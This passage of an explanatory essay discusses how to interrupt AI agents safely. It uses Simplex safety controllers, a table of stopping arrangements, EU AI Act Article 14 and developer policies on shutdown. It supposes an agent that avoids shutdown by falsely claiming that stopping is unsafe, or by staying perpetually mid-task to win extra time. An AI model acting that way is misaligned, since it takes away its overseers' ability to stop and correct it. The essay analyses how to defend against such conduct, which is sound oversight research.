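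Suppose a train is moving at 20 metres a second towards the end of its track, and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre a second every second. It needs 20²/2 = 200 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every half second, the complex controller could accelerate the train to 20.5 metres a second between checks, using up about 10 metres of track and raising the stopping distance to about 210 metres. The module therefore has to switch while about 220 metres of track remain.

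According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the safety guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. If all the controllers share an operating system, one crash can disable them together, which is a common-cause failure.

For the billing agent, a recoverable state would be one from which a tested recovery program can finish or undo the current customer's move. The decision module would block any action that leads to an unrecoverable state, such as deleting records that have no backup. Engineers would have to list the recoverable states by hand, because no formula identifies them for customer records as one does for braking. That seems feasible for a routine job like this one, but much less so for an agent with open-ended instructions, such as running a marketing campaign.

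### Three ways to stop

| Arrangement | What happens after the signal | When it works best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate halt | The agent loses its access at once | The agent is doing serious damage | The task stays half-finished |
| Fixed shutdown procedure | A program or a person carries out steps chosen in advance | The task is routine and its possible states are known | The steps may be wrong or may not fit the situation |
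| The agent's own judgement | The agent chooses where to stop and what to tidy up | The task is unfamiliar and the agent is trustworthy | The agent's judgement may be the reason for stopping it |

A fixed procedure can be wrong, as the reversed pressures at the Superior refinery showed. But people can review and test it before they need it, whereas an agent's judgement about a new situation is hard to test in advance. A firm can also combine the three arrangements, as with the short time limit suggested for the billing agent.

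### Should people let the agent finish?

The argument for letting an agent finish or tidy up has four premises:

1. At some points in a task, stopping does more harm than carrying on to the next safe interruption point.
2. The agent knows better than anyone else which point it has reached.
3. Nobody else can take over in time.
4. In the extra time, the agent will do less harm than the half-finished task would.

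The first premise is clearly true of many tasks, including the billing move. The second is often true, although an agent may not know whether its last request went through. The third depends on the firm's setup, because a good log and a recovery program can make it false. The fourth depends on the agent's competence and motives.

An agent trying to avoid shutdown would also say that stopping now is unsafe, so how much weight the claim deserves depends on how much people trusted the agent beforehand. For illustration, suppose stopping is unsafe 20% of the time. An honest agent makes the claim only in those cases, while an agent avoiding shutdown always makes it. If only 1% of agents are avoiding shutdown, about 95% of the claims come from honest agents. But if staff already think there is a 50% chance that this agent is avoiding shutdown, the claim should raise their estimate to about 83%.

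Checking whether the claim is true does not fully answer the objection, because an agent that gets extra time whenever it is in the middle of something could gain by always being in the middle of something. Bob's car made braking dangerous in this way, though no one designed it to deceive.

### Why the reason for stopping matters

People may stop the billing agent because of outside events, such as maintenance on the new system or a price change. These events give no reason to doubt the fourth premise, so the agent can finish moving its current customer within a time limit.

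If staff stop the agent because they suspect that an attacker controls it, or because it has been opening records it does not need, they doubt the fourth premise. They should cut off its access and have another party clean up, much as an airliner cuts off a faulty flight computer and gives its work to another. *S3A* (2012) applies Simplex to a similar case, in which malware has infected the complex controller. Its decision module monitors the computer system as well as the physical machine, because an infected controller may misbehave before the machine shows any sign of it.

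The other party needs its own access to both billing systems and to a log the agent could not alter. Preferably, it should not be another copy of the same model, which might have the same flaw. It also has to find any work the agent handed to other agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes reliable tracking of delegated tasks, so that authorized overseers can stop those too, and procedures for resuming safely if the interruption proves unwarranted.

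Staff will often notice something odd before they know why it happened. They can then keep the agent from acting, ask it what it has left unfinished, and check its answer against the log. If the agent reports that an account is still frozen, for example, someone else can confirm this and lift the freeze.

### The law and the developers' rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. If the state must be safe for everyone who depends on the system, a button that stops an agent but leaves people locked out of a service they need would not meet the requirement.

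This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The billing agent would probably fall outside both groups.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, leaves more to the agent's judgement. It advises Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it partway, because an incomplete action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. It also warns against assuming that refusal is automatically safe. But when people with the proper authority decide to stop Claude, Anthropic wants it to express any disagreement openly, for example by arguing for more time to finish, and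 not to resist.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, prohibits them from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals. A model that works on its own for a long time must have an agreed scope that covers acceptable side effects, when to pause for approval, and a "shutdown timer", which is a time or condition at which the work must stop. An agent that knows its deadline can plan to reach a safe interruption point before it. Orseau and Armstrong left this kind of preparation for later research. The timer does not help with an emergency stop, which may come at any moment.
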